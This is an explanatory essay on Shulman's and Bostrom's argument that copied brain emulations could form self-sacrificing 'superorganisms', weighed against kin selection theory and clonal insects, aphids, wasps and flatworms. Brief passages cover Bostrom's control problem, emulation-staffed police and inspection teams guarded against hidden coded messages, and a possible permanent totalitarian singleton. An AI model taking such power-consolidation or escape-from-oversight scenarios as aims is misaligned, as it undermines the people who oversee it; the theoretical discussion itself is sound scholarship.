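# Insect Colonies as a Model for Clans of Copied Brain Emulations

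## What do Shulman and Bostrom claim, and what part do insects play in it?

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one, but if somebody did, its owner could copy it like any other file and turn one skilled worker into a million. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour groups of copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for aims they share. He called these groups superorganisms, a word biologists had long used for colonies of ants and bees. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the argument in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he likened the members of such a group to the insects in a colony.

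### Emulations and clans

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. Shulman leaves open whether emulations would have mental states. His argument requires only that they could do almost any job a person can.

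Human brain emulation is a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026). The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the individual connections between neurons is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Google Research announced the largest complete map to date, of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, in *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026). Enthusiasts have since run simulations on this map, but Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that these are not emulated flies, because the map gives the number of connections between neurons without their strength or delay.

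A template is the saved state of an emulation from which its owner makes copies. A clan is all the emulation copies that descend from one scanned person. Some members of a clan may have diverged minutes ago and others may have spent years in different jobs, so they do not necessarily share the same knowledge or, in time, the same values.

### Two meanings of "superorganism"

Eusocial animals live in colonies where generations overlap, members care for the young together, and some members reproduce little or not at all. All ants and termites are eusocial, as are several species of bees and wasps. In a typical ant colony, a queen lays the eggs while her daughters, the workers, feed the larvae, find food and defend the nest. The entomologist William Morton Wheeler was the first to call such colonies superorganisms. According to *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms*, he compared the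 queen to the egg from which an animal's body grows and the specialised castes to the body's tissues.

Some colonies do sometimes behave this way. In *Differentiated Anti-Predation Responses in a Superorganism*, O’Shea-Wheller, Sendova-Franks and Franks (2015) simulated predator attacks on colonies of the ant *Temnothorax albipennis* that were looking for a new home. The colonies evacuated the nest when the researchers removed ants from inside it, and retreated into the nest when they removed scouts from the edge of the explored area. In both cases the whole colony reacted much as a single animal might.

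Some biologists now apply a stricter test for a superorganism, which concerns only who breeds. *Unexpected worker mating and colony-founding in a superorganism* sets out the conditions: queens mate only after they emerge as adults and then store the sperm for life, a female's caste is settled before she emerges, and workers never mate.

Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations, each willing to sacrifice itself "in pursuit of the shared aims of the superorganism". Because his definition concerns what members are willing to do, a clan in which any member might serve as the next template would meet it, but would not meet the biologists' definition.

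### The argument

Shulman presented the idea at Oxford on 27 January 2010, in a talk titled *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. In the abstract, he wrote of "software superorganisms" comparable to the social insects or to multicellular life, and he meant intelligent programs of all kinds. The seven-page paper that the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published the same year covers only emulations.

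1. **Copies are cheap.** A new worker costs only the hardware that runs it. As long as skilled emulations earn more than that hardware costs to rent, it pays to make more of them, until wages have fallen to bare running costs.
2. **Willingness to be deleted is valuable.** An employer can run such an emulation for one short job, delete it and give the hardware to a fresh copy. Some people already hold views about identity or duty that would incline them to accept this.
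3. **Competition rewards lineages that have it.** When everyone earns just enough to keep running, even a modest advantage in productivity lets one lineage outbid the others for hardware. The losers can no longer afford to exist.
4. **Such lineages come to dominate unless a world authority prevents it.** One country could ban the practice, but if economies double in size every few weeks, a rival without the ban would soon outgrow it and might overpower it. Only an authority over all countries could hold the pressure back.

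Shulman calls the authority in the last step a singleton, a term he takes from Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everybody follows and helps to enforce.

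The argument depends mostly on its third step, where Shulman assumes something close to a perfectly competitive market. If wages stayed well above running costs, a self-concerned emulation could be somewhat less productive than its rivals and still cover its costs. Shulman is fairly cautious. He writes that the advantages "could easily" lead to dominance in an unregulated market, and he calls the whole paper a very brief sketch. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work on emulations Shulman draws on, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that property rights and contracts could secure most of the same gains.

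### How much insect biology the texts contain

Insects play a very small part. Shulman mentions the social insects in one clause at the start of his second section, in a list with kin altruism, multicellular life and emulation superorganisms. His only point about all four is that their evolution depends on the benefits of cooperation, and that larger benefits create stronger evolutionary pressure. He then discusses what those benefits would be for emulations and does not return to insects.

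Bostrom's section "Superorganisms and scale economies" contains one sentence on the subject. He writes that emulations wholly altruistic toward their copy-siblings would cooperate even without elaborate incentive schemes, like the cells in a body or the insects in a eusocial colony. He later uses "eusocial emulations" to mean self-sacrificing ones. This stretches the term, since he doesn't mention overlapping generations, care of the young or a non-breeding caste.

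Neither text states Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to work out when a trait for helping relatives will spread. Shulman includes one part of the rule, the benefit of helping, but he gives no measure of how closely helper and helped are related and no threshold that the benefit has to pass. Neither text describes a real colony. The four steps above come from labour economics and a general idea of selection, and the insects illustrate their conclusion.

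### Bostrom's change to the argument

Shulman defines his superorganisms as groups of *related* emulations, yet he also remarks that their specific reason for being willing to be deleted is not essential. An emulation might accept deletion because it regards a copy's survival as its own, or it might accept it as a soldier accepts death for her country, and be just as useful. If so, it is not obvious why the members need to be related.

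Bostrom concludes that the members of a superorganism need not be copies of one template. On his account, they must all be "fully committed to a common goal", and descent from one template is only one way to achieve that. People who discussed these ideas online were already using the word "superorganism" more loosely. *Superorganism*, a wiki entry by Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala (2012) for the discussion site LessWrong, allows a superorganism to consist of scans of many different people. This matters in practice because an organisation staffed from a single template has only that person's talents to draw on, although Bostrom notes that it could recover a good deal of variety by training some copies as accountants and others as engineers.

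Common descent is not enough to make a clan a superorganism either, as Bostrom points out in an endnote. Suppose Bob is selfish and somebody copies him. The copy is just as selfish, so each cares about himself rather than the other. Their goals conflict even though their minds match exactly at the moment of copying, because each goal refers to whoever holds it.

The remaining question is how to shape the agents' motives, which is related to what Bostrom calls the control problem, the problem of making sure that a powerful artificial agent does what its makers want. A complete solution would let makers build an agent with any final goal they liked. A superorganism requires only that its makers can produce many agents with the same nontrivial final goal, even if they weren't free to choose that goal. So a group could be perfectly united behind an aim that its makers would not have chosen.

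Put this way, the point applies to any digital agents whose motives someone can partly select, which is close to the scope of Shulman's original talk. It also explains the "scale economies" in Bostrom's title. Large organisations waste effort on supervision and office politics because their members have their own interests, and this waste limits how big they can usefully become. With less of it, firms and states could grow larger. Bostrom offers this as one of several factors that might turn a world of many competing powers into a singleton.

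### Police, treaties and existential risk

All the political consequences Shulman draws depend on the saved template. Before making any copies, a government could put an emulation through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect its software directly, until it was satisfied that the emulation was loyal. Every copy would start out with the same loyalties. Experience might change them, so each copy would work for a short period before being replaced by a fresh one from the same saved state. A government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of these like-minded officials, and could even have one for every other resident. Shulman thinks such a force could ban weapons of mass destruction, regulate experiments on emulations or uphold a liberal democratic constitution. It could also create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Bostrom quotes this passage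 at length and adds that the first effect would seem to be to consolidate power, possibly in fewer hands.

The same technique could help rival states trust each other. Shulman imagines two powers, each governed by copies from its own superorganism. Both want to restrict a dangerous technology, but each expects the other to cheat. They set up joint inspection teams containing copies from both sides. The teams run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and all their members see the same sensor feeds. Each member can independently alert the world to a violation. Messages are public, and they are kept short so that nobody can hide a code in them. The teams regularly return to a saved state, so a country can let them in without worrying that they will carry its military secrets home. Shulman suggests that with enough participants, the arrangement would amount to a singleton.

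Resetting the inspectors solves the problem of spying, which Bostrom lists among the ordinary drawbacks of verification. But an inspector who has been reset cannot follow up an earlier suspicion unless somebody keeps a record of it, and Shulman does not say who would. Bostrom is also less sure than Shulman that inspection would get easier overall, because digital minds could design a weapon while leaving little physical trace, and new methods of concealment would arrive along with new methods of detection.

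Shulman finally asks how superorganisms affect existential risk, meaning the risk of an event that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He thinks they make a singleton easier to form, which raises the risk of a singleton with objectionable values but lowers the risk of competition that never stops.

The worry about competition comes from Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one of his scenarios, uploads (his word for emulations) hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules, until an advanced economy contains nobody who is conscious. In another, the workers remain conscious but do only drudgery. Bostrom does not predict either outcome, but he claims that if selection were leading to one of them, only a singleton could prevent it, because any smaller power that spent resources on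 a good life for its members would be outcompeted by powers that did not.

Superorganisms would still compete with one another. Shulman expects them to face strong pressure to adopt changes to the emulation software that raise output at some risk of insanity or altered values, because a group that fell behind could drop below subsistence. He therefore finds it plausible that emulations would try to create a singleton if they could, and would do so before spreading into space, since afterward it might be too late. He does not estimate whether superorganisms would add more risk than they remove.

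If selection had already given the emulations inhuman values by the time they united, the singleton they formed would preserve those values. Shulman advises selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations for benevolence, so that the superorganisms that grow from them, and any singleton they later form, stay closer to human values.

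## Does kin selection predict that exact copies would sacrifice themselves?

Kin selection is natural selection of a trait through its effects on relatives who are likely to carry the same genes. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when such a trait will spread. His rule includes a measure of kinship and a threshold, both of which Shulman and Bostrom leave out. Applied to exact copies, the rule favours sacrifice whenever the other copies gain more than the one that sacrifices itself loses. But the rule describes which traits spread over generations, whereas the first copies of a human brain would have the motives of the person who was scanned.

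### Hamilton's rule

Suppose a gene leads its carrier to have c fewer offspring so that a relative can have b more. For simplicity, suppose also that offspring get all their genes from one parent and that 10% of the population carries this gene.

1. The offspring that the helper gives up would certainly have carried the gene. That is 90 percentage points above the population average.
2. If the helper benefits a stranger, the stranger's extra offspring carry the gene 10% of the time. This is exactly average, so they do nothing to make the gene more common.
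3. Relatedness, r, is how much likelier than a random member of the population the recipient is to share the helper's genes. A relative with r = 1/2 has the gene through shared descent half the time, and otherwise has the stranger's 10% chance. The total is 55%, or 45 points above average.
4. Each extra offspring of that relative is therefore worth half of one of the helper's own. The gene spreads if 45b is greater than 90c, which is the same as b/2 > c. For any relative, the condition is rb > c.

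The condition does not depend on the starting frequency. In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) quote Hamilton's values of r, which include 1 for clones and 1/2 for siblings. The table shows how large a benefit must be to justify a sacrifice that costs 1.

| Recipient | r | Benefit must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1 | 1 |
| Full sister in ants, bees and wasps | 3/4 | 4/3 |
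| Full sibling in most animals | 1/2 | 2 |
| Half-sibling | 1/4 | 4 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 8 |

The 3/4 comes from haplodiploidy, the system that determines sex in ants, bees and wasps. Unfertilised eggs develop into males and fertilised eggs into females, as *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) explains. A male therefore has only one set of chromosomes, and he passes all of it to every daughter. Full sisters share all the genes they get from their father, which are half of their total, and on average half of the genes they get from their mother. Their relatedness is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, so a female is more closely related to her full sister than to her own daughter (1/2).

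Biologists once thought haplodiploidy explained why so many eusocial species are ants, bees and wasps. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010) describe in *The evolution of eusociality* how this idea failed. Termites had never fitted it, and researchers then found eusocial beetles, shrimps and mole rats, none of which are haplodiploid. A haplodiploid female is also related to her brothers by only 1/4, so a worker who raises equal numbers of sisters and brothers is related to them by 1/2 on average, the same as to her own offspring.

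### Deleting a tired copy

Shulman thinks that replacing each worker after one short job with a fresh copy, saved at its most productive, might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Hamilton's rule is about reproduction, so we can apply it only if we assume that a clan spends its earnings on running more copies of itself. Suppose a tired copy, left running, would earn enough to fund one new copy, while a fresh copy on the same hardware would earn enough to fund two. Replacing the tired copy then gives up one new copy to gain two, which between clones is a net gain of one. If the replacement were only as closely related as a sibling, the gain would count half and the swap would break even. If it came from an unrelated clan, selection would work against copies willing to accept the swap.

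Clones also have no reason to compete over who reproduces. Wild and West imagine a colony of two, in which a queen has f offspring with a worker's help. If they swapped roles, the worker would gain f offspring of her own but lose rf, the indirect benefit of helping. Her net gain, f − rf, is positive whenever r is below 1, so each of them does better as the breeder. For clones, r = 1 and the gain is zero. In a clan of emulations, selection would therefore not favor one copy over another as the next template. This is probably the best support that kin selection gives Shulman's argument.

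One can easily overstate the gain from a deletion by counting it twice. A copy may both benefit from earlier deletions and make way for later copies, but Wild and West explain that each benefit should be credited only to the individual who provided it. Double counting would make the net benefit between clones 2b − c, so a deletion could look worthwhile even if it destroyed nearly twice as much as it created.

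A new copy also inherits all the beliefs and loyalties in its template, so the relevant r is relatedness in whatever makes it accept deletion. This r is 1 at the moment of copying, but falls if some copies later change their minds, even though they all descend from the same scanned person. Replacing copies after a short working life, as Shulman proposes, would keep r close to 1.

### When relatedness of 1 gains nothing

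Relatedness depends on how similar two individuals are compared with the rest of the population. Nowak and colleagues give the formula as R = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄), where Q is the similarity of two interacting individuals and Q̄ is the average similarity in the population. An emulation that helps only its own clan has Q = 1, so R is also 1 as long as other lineages exist. Once the clan has replaced them all, Q̄ is 1 too and the formula gives 0/0, because the clan has no one left to outcompete. An emulation that helps whoever is running nearby loses the advantage sooner, since its neighbours become no more similar to it than average. So kin selection might explain how a self-sacrificing clan came to dominate, but it gives less reason to expect the clan to stay self-sacrificing.

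The other limit applies when relatives compete for the same resources. Kanwal and Gardner (2022), in *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal*, analyse animals that live in patches with a fixed number of breeding places. If an altruist's help keeps more of its neighbours alive, some of them will take breeding places from its other relatives. When animals leave their patch at a fixed rate, helping spreads if

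rb − c − ar(b − c) > 0,

where a is the extent to which the extra survivors compete locally. For siblings with a = 1/2, the benefit needed to justify a cost of 1 rises from 2 to 3. For clones the left side simplifies to (1 − a)(b − c). The benefit still only has to exceed the cost, but the advantage shrinks as competition becomes more local, and at a = 1 it disappears.

Fig wasps come close to this extreme. In many species the males have no wings and mate inside the fruit where they hatched, so they compete only with the other males there. Some have huge mandibles that can sever a rival's limbs or head. West, Pen and Griffin report in *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives* that injuries were no less common in species where the competing males were more closely related. A male gains nothing by sparing one brother if that brother then takes matings from another.

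Animals can partly escape competition with relatives by moving away. The biologist P. D. Taylor had earlier modeled animals that disperse at a fixed rate and found that staying near home increases both relatedness and competition between relatives, with effects on altruism that exactly cancel. In Kanwal and Gardner's model, animals left more readily when a patch was crowded. The extra survivors that altruism produced then moved away and competed with strangers, so altruism did better in populations that dispersed less. Simulations of 50,000 breeders over 20,000 generations agreed with the mathematics.

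A clan of emulations could do something similar by renting hardware elsewhere. In the market Shulman describes, clans bid against one another for the same machines, so a is low and selection favors self-sacrifice. If a government instead gave each clan a quota of hardware that it could not trade or enlarge, a would be 1. An employer would still profit from deleting tired workers, but accepting the deletions would no longer help the clan grow by taking hardware from its rivals.

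### Did relatedness matter in insects?

If relatedness helped eusociality evolve, it should have begun in species whose females mated with only one male, because sisters with different fathers are less closely related. Scientific American reported that researchers led by William Hughes of the University of Leeds tested this in 2008 on 267 eusocial species of bees, wasps and ants. They used a family tree of living species to infer how their ancestors mated. All eight origins of eusociality in the sample traced back to ancestors whose females had only one mate. Females with more than two mates appeared only in lineages whose workers had become permanently sterile and could therefore no longer leave to breed.

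*The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* raises a fairly serious objection to this study. Most ancestral species in the whole group seem to have mated singly, so the ancestors of the eusocial species probably would have done so in any case. The same method would also find that all eight origins occurred in haplodiploid species. Edward O. Wilson, the entomologist who co-wrote the 2010 paper with Nowak, told Scientific American that Hughes had left out many lineages that never became eusocial.

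Later models define the role of relatedness more precisely. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* puts measurements from the wasp *P. gallicus* into a model of how helping spreads. At the observed colony growth rate, helping could spread only if females mated once and daughters helped for enough of the early season. With a much higher growth rate, it could have spread even if females had two or three mates. This is the trade-off in Hamilton's rule, where a large enough benefit makes up for lower relatedness. In *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, Davies and Gardner (2018) revisited a model that had found no consistent effect of single mating. They allowed for genes that make workers partly sterile and concluded that single mating does promote sterility.

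Nowak and colleagues rejected the idea that relatedness causes eusociality. They noted that a vast number of species are haplodiploid or reproduce clonally, yet gall-making aphids are the only major clonal group known to be eusocial. In their view, eusociality arises from a defensible nest with food within reach, and relatedness is high because offspring stay in that nest. They also argued that Hamilton's approach works mathematically only under narrow conditions, such as when individuals interact in pairs and the effects add up. But many jobs in a colony need several workers at once.

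The following year, 137 biologists replied in *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* (Abbot, Abe and colleagues, 2011) that Hamilton's theory is as general as the genetic theory of natural selection and requires none of those conditions, although particular models often assume them for convenience. They also pointed out that the theory had explained up to 96% of the variation between species in studies of how parents divide their investment between sons and daughters, compared with an average of 5.4% for studies in ecology and evolution. This is good evidence that relatedness shapes behaviour among animals that are already social, but less direct evidence about how eusociality began.

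The two sides later moved closer on the role of high relatedness, the point that matters most for clones. *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* (Liao, Rong and Queller 2015) re-examined the 2010 model and found that relatedness was a cause of eusociality after all. Nowak and Benjamin Allen disputed this analysis. According to *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* (Queller, Rong and Liao 2015), they explained that the 2010 paper was not meant to say that relatedness is unimportant, only that other factors decide which species become eusocial if relatedness is high and constant. Queller and his co-authors replied that this is obvious from Hamilton's rule. In a clan of exact copies, relatedness is as high as it can be, so whether kin selection favors sacrifice depends on the costs and benefits. Eusocial clones are rare, which suggests that in nature the benefits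 are seldom large enough.

### What the first copies would want

Biologists often write as if animals were trying to spread their genes. Wild and West, for example, describe an imaginary animal as having a "change of heart", but add that this language is only a device. A worker ant does not have to know or care how closely she is related to her sisters. She only has to inherit a disposition to help them that selection favored in earlier generations. The first copies of a scanned person would have no history of selection for helping their copies.

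Suppose deleting one copy of Selfish Bob, from Bostrom's endnote, would let his clan run two more. With r = 1, b = 2 and c = 1, the sacrifice satisfies Hamilton's rule (rb > c). But the Bob due for deletion wants to survive himself, so he refuses. Kin selection would not change his mind. It would only let clans whose members accept deletion outgrow his.

Identical twins, the closest thing to clones among humans, also have a relatedness of 1, but they are so rare that human evolution has had little opportunity to produce a special willingness to die for a twin. Twins are also an imperfect guide to emulations because, unlike newly made copies, they don't share memories.

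People would carry out the first round of selection. Shulman expects the best candidates for scanning to combine high productivity with suitable values and views about identity. One such person could supply millions of workers, so it would hardly matter if most people refused. He suggests several reasons why someone might agree.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, such as an overlapping chain of memories and intentions. Someone who accepts this might consider being deleted and replaced by a copy saved last night no worse than forgetting an evening out. The loss grows with the time since the copy was saved, so this view makes deletion much easier to accept after an hour's task than after a year's work.

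Shulman supports this route with a 2009 survey of professional philosophers. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) says the survey covered 931 people in 99 departments. One question was about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that the person dies. In the 2020 survey, 35% chose survival and 40% death, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, but the two surveys covered different populations, so their results cannot be compared directly. The later survey also asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, which is closer to Shulman's subject, and 27% leaned towards survival and 54% towards death.

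Even the people who chose survival may not accept what Shulman's argument requires. As he acknowledges, the teletransporter question concerns a person's future descendant. A deleted worker and its replacement are more like siblings, since both descend from the same saved state and neither from the other. A philosopher may also believe that she would survive and still be frightened when the time came.

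Devotion to a cause might lead copies to accept deletion. Shulman suggests that a patriotic soldier might die a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Similarly, someone who judges acts by their consequences might accept replacement by an emulation that would do more good. However, soldiers generally risk their lives in emergencies, while a superorganism's members would have to accept deletion after routine office work, so they would need a cause which that work served.

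An employer could train copies to be willing to sacrifice themselves by trying different kinds of education on thousands or millions of them, keeping the most willing and making the next generation from those. This might work well, but Shulman's method involves deleting the rest to free their hardware. The early copies would have to accept deletion before the training had taught them to, or the employer would have to delete them without their consent.

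**Caring about one's descendants.** The last argument could work even for Bob. Suppose A is about to be replaced by two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both because both will be his future selves. If B could give up 1 unit so that C gained 3, A would want B to do it, but B will refuse if he cares only about himself. Shulman points out that A therefore has a selfish reason to make B and C care about each other as much as about themselves.

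Parents are in a similar position. A mother is equally related to two of her children, so by Hamilton's rule she does best if one helps the other whenever b > c, while each child does best to help only when b > 2c. She can only influence children who already have their own interests, whereas A could change his motives before he is copied. He would need a reliable way to do this, and he would have to use it before the copying, because a selfish B has no reason to accept the change afterwards.

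## How do real colonies and animal clones behave?

Some aphids, parasitic wasps and flatworms live in groups of genetically identical animals, where some members are soldiers that fight for the rest and seldom or never reproduce. These groups resemble a clan of emulations more closely than ordinary ant or honeybee colonies do, because the members of those colonies are not clones. But few clonal animals have soldiers, and those that cooperate can still suffer from intruders and from members that breed at the group's expense.

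### Clones with soldiers

Aphids reproduce without sex for most of their life cycle, so a mother and her descendants form a clone. In some species the mother makes a gall, a hollow growth on a plant, and her offspring live inside it. Some of the young act as soldiers. In *Social aphids*, Kutsukake and Simon describe soldiers of *Tuberaphis styraci* that stab predators with their mouthparts and inject venom. Soldiers of other species push waste out of the gall. Discover's *Aphid Suicide Squads Save Colonies With Body Ooze* reports that if a predator breaks through the wall of a *Nipponaphis monzeni* gall, the soldiers fill the hole with their own body fluid, and some die doing so.

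Whether soldiers can reproduce depends on the species. The University of Cambridge describes a bamboo aphid whose soldiers neither feed nor grow up. According to *Ecological correlates of sociality in Pemphigus aphids, with a partial phylogeny*, soldiers of the poplar aphid *Pemphigus spyrothecae* can mature and reproduce if enough time remains before the tree sheds its leaves. Few probably get the chance. In *Clonal mixing in the soldier-producing aphid Pemphigus spyrothecae*, Johnson, Whitfield and colleagues (2002) note that soldiers stay in their first stage of growth about three times as long as other young, and that most of those born later in the season probably die without reproducing. Soldiers make up between a quarter and a half of the gall's population.

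The wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* lays its eggs in moth eggs, and each wasp embryo then splits repeatedly into clones inside the growing caterpillar. One egg can produce more than 2,000 identical wasps, according to *Long-read genome assembly of the Japanese parasitic wasp Copidosoma floridanum*. Most of the cloned embryos become ordinary larvae, but some become sterile soldiers that have large mandibles and attack competitors inside the caterpillar.

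A female wasp commonly lays one male and one female egg in the same host, so the caterpillar contains a clone of brothers and a clone of sisters. Soldier larvae from the female clone then kill most of the brothers. *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive for the killed male* presents a model in which this benefits both clones, because a few males can fertilise all the females and any others would mainly compete with their clone-mates for partners. The best killing rate in the model was about 94–98% of the males, which agrees well with field data. Kinship does not seem to restrain the soldiers. Dunn, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp*, tested whether female soldiers would attack less closely related brothers more, and found that they attacked closely related brothers more.

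Killing male larvae is fairly similar to deleting surplus emulations, since an individual dies and its clone gains. The paper on mass killing calls this self-sacrifice, but the males don't have to be willing, because others kill them. The killing is therefore more like an employer deleting copies without asking them than like the volunteers in Shulman's argument.

Parasitic flatworms called trematodes form clones inside snails. About a decade before 2024, researchers reported evidence of a soldier caste in the genus *Himasthla*, according to *Freshwater trematodes differ from marine trematodes in patterns*. Soldiers in some of these species may still contain inactive reproductive tissue. Dan Metz and Ryan Hechinger then found a species, *Haplorchis pumilio*, whose soldiers have none. UC San Diego's *Human-Infecting Parasite Produces Sterile Soldiers Like Ants and Termites* sets out their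 evidence:

- Every soldier lacked reproductive organs, whereas even unborn reproductive worms had detectable ones.
- Soldiers were about half as long as reproductive worms but had mouths five times larger, and no worm had proportions in between.
- Soldiers consistently attacked other parasites in trials, while reproductive worms hardly ever did.

The flatworm *H. pumilio*, which has a caste of sterile soldiers, caused around 94% of the deaths that invasive trematode species in Southern California inflicted on one another in the same snail. So a sterile caste can give a clone a large advantage over its competitors. The owner of a clan could separate workers from breeders just as strictly by never saving a worker's state as a template. But unlike a flatworm soldier, the worker would still contain everything needed to copy it.

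Biologists disagree about whether any of these animals are eusocial. *The weird eusociality of polyembryonic parasites* notes that *Copidosoma* and similar wasps lack overlapping generations, one of the usual requirements, and suggests "fortress defenders" as an alternative name.

### Why so few clones have soldiers

There are about 4,400 species of aphids, and Kutsukake and Simon count just over 80 (roughly 2%) that are social, although almost all aphids reproduce clonally for part of the year. Stern and Foster (1996), in *The Evolution of Soldiers in Aphids*, ask why altruism is so rare in clonal animals when kin selection ought to favour it.

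One possible reason is that aphids can walk into other clones' galls. Johnson and colleagues compared the DNA of 277 *P. spyrothecae* aphids from thirteen galls and found that on average 10.4% did not belong to the founder's clone, though the figure ranged from zero to 59%. The only earlier detailed survey, by Abbot and others in 2001, found that 41% of the occupants in seven galls of a related species, *P. obesinymphae*, were outsiders. These intruders did not help defend the gall and matured faster than usual, so the resident soldiers protected them while they put their own effort into breeding.

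Intruders reduce the genetic benefit of a soldier's sacrifice. Suppose her help benefits everyone in the gall equally and the intruders are unrelated to her. If 41% of the occupants are intruders, her average relatedness to the others is 0.59. By Hamilton's rule, selection then favors a sacrifice only if the total benefit to the others is more than about 1.7 times her own loss. In a pure clone, the benefit only has to exceed her loss, and with 10.4% intruders it has to exceed about 1.1 times her loss.

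However, mixing does not seem to explain which species have soldiers. *P. obesinymphae* has soldiers despite its many intruders. Keigo Uematsu and colleagues compared the bamboo aphid that has sterile soldiers with another bamboo aphid that has none, and found mixed clones in both. Having something to defend may matter more. All known soldier-producing aphids belong to groups that form galls. Johnson and colleagues think galls were probably important in the evolution of soldiers because they are valuable, last a long time, have a small entrance and keep most intruders out.

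Stern and Foster place clonal animals on a scale by how permanently their members are attached. The cells of a body stay in contact for life, so an outsider has little chance of joining them. Aphids move about separately, so different clones can easily mix. Emulations running on rented computers would be closer to the aphids. An emulation from another clan might pass itself off as a member, use the clan's hardware and leave the sacrifices to others. According to Johnson and colleagues, no aphid is known to recognise and expel intruders from other clones, but a clan of emulations could at least keep a record of every copy it made.

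### Honeybees and worker policing

Honeybee workers are less closely related to each other than members of a clone are. The queen mates with many males, so most of her daughters are half-sisters, with a relatedness of 1/4. If ten males each fathered a tenth of the workers, the average relatedness between two workers would be 0.3.

The number of males that fathered a colony's workers affects how a worker should respond when another worker lays eggs. Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they have ovaries, and their unfertilised eggs develop into males. A worker is related to the queen's sons by 1/4. Her relatedness to another worker's son is half her relatedness to that worker, so it is 3/8 for a full sister's son and 1/8 for a half-sister's. In a colony with one father, she should therefore prefer other workers' sons to the queen's. With more than two fathers who contribute equally, she should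 prefer the queen's sons and stop other workers from breeding. Honeybee workers do this by removing worker-laid eggs, a form of policing.

Hammond and Keller (2004) tested this explanation in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, using genetic data from 50 species of ants, bees and wasps to identify the males' mothers. In 43 of these species, workers were more closely related to one another's sons than to the queen's. If relatedness alone determined who produced the males, workers would have produced most of them in those 43 species, but in 30 of the 43 they produced fewer than 10%. Across the whole sample, the share of worker-produced males did not rise significantly with the workers' relatedness to them.

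Hammond and Keller concluded that the harm uncontrolled breeding does to a colony is an important reason for policing. Workers who lay eggs have less time to find food and rear young, and the colony may end up with more male larvae than it can feed. Hammond and Keller counted males, so they could not always distinguish policing from workers not laying eggs. They also had too few species to rule out a small effect of relatedness. But if policing evolves because uncontrolled breeding harms the colony, it could evolve among clones too. In a clan of emulations, a worker who made unauthorised copies of herself would use up hardware that the clan had meant for something else, even if every copy was loyal.

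### Executions among clonal raider ants

The clonal raider ant, *Cerapachys biroi*, allows a much cleaner test of policing. It has no queens, and every worker can produce daughters without mating. Kronauer, Tsuji and colleagues (2013), in *Non–nest mate discrimination and clonal colony structure in the parthenogenetic ant*, examined 225 workers from 22 colonies on Okinawa. No colony contained more than one asexual lineage, and average relatedness within colonies was 0.99. They calculated this figure from how many genetic markers two nestmates shared and, unlike Hamilton's r, did not adjust it for relatedness in the rest of the population. It shows that nestmates were almost identical, and the comparison with copies depends on that similarity.

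The ants nevertheless kill some of their nestmates. Several workers drag the victim out of the nest, hold her by the legs, and bite and sting her for hours or days. Teseo, Kronauer and colleagues watched eleven colonies for 13 months to find out why (*Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant*, 2013).

A colony alternates between two phases. For about 18 days the ants stay in the nest and lay eggs. When the larvae hatch, the workers stop laying and spend about 16 days raiding other ants' nests for food. Teseo and colleagues showed that the larvae cause this change. In experimental groups without larvae, workers developed active ovaries and could lay eggs within five to nine days, while in groups with larvae the ovaries stayed inactive.

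Most of the victims had failed to respond to the larvae. About 85% of the attacks with recorded timing took place in the foraging phase, when the victims' ovaries were as active as those of normal egg-layers in the laying phase. Of 201 attacked ants, 92.5% had four to six ovarioles, the tubes in which eggs develop, compared with about 5% of ants in a normal colony. Of 198 attackers, 93.4% had two. The victims were about a month old and had just finished their first laying phase.

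Teseo and colleagues considered whether the victims came from a separate lineage exploiting the colony. In eight colonies, victims and attackers were identical at every genetic marker tested. Two other colonies each contained two genotypes that differed by a single variant, but neither genotype was more common among the victims. The researchers estimated that between 0.09% and 0.9% of ants are attacked, which seems too many for new mutations to explain. They suspect that most cases are due to epigenetic differences, which change how genes are used without altering the DNA sequence, but they did not measure these differences directly.

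The benefit to the colony is also partly an inference. An ant that ignores the larvae could lay more often than her nestmates, so a colony of such ants might be expected to grow faster and take over. Since this has not happened, Teseo and colleagues reason that the cycle must be worth protecting. They add that policing might have begun as a response to genetic conflict in a sexual ancestor, even if it now serves the whole colony.

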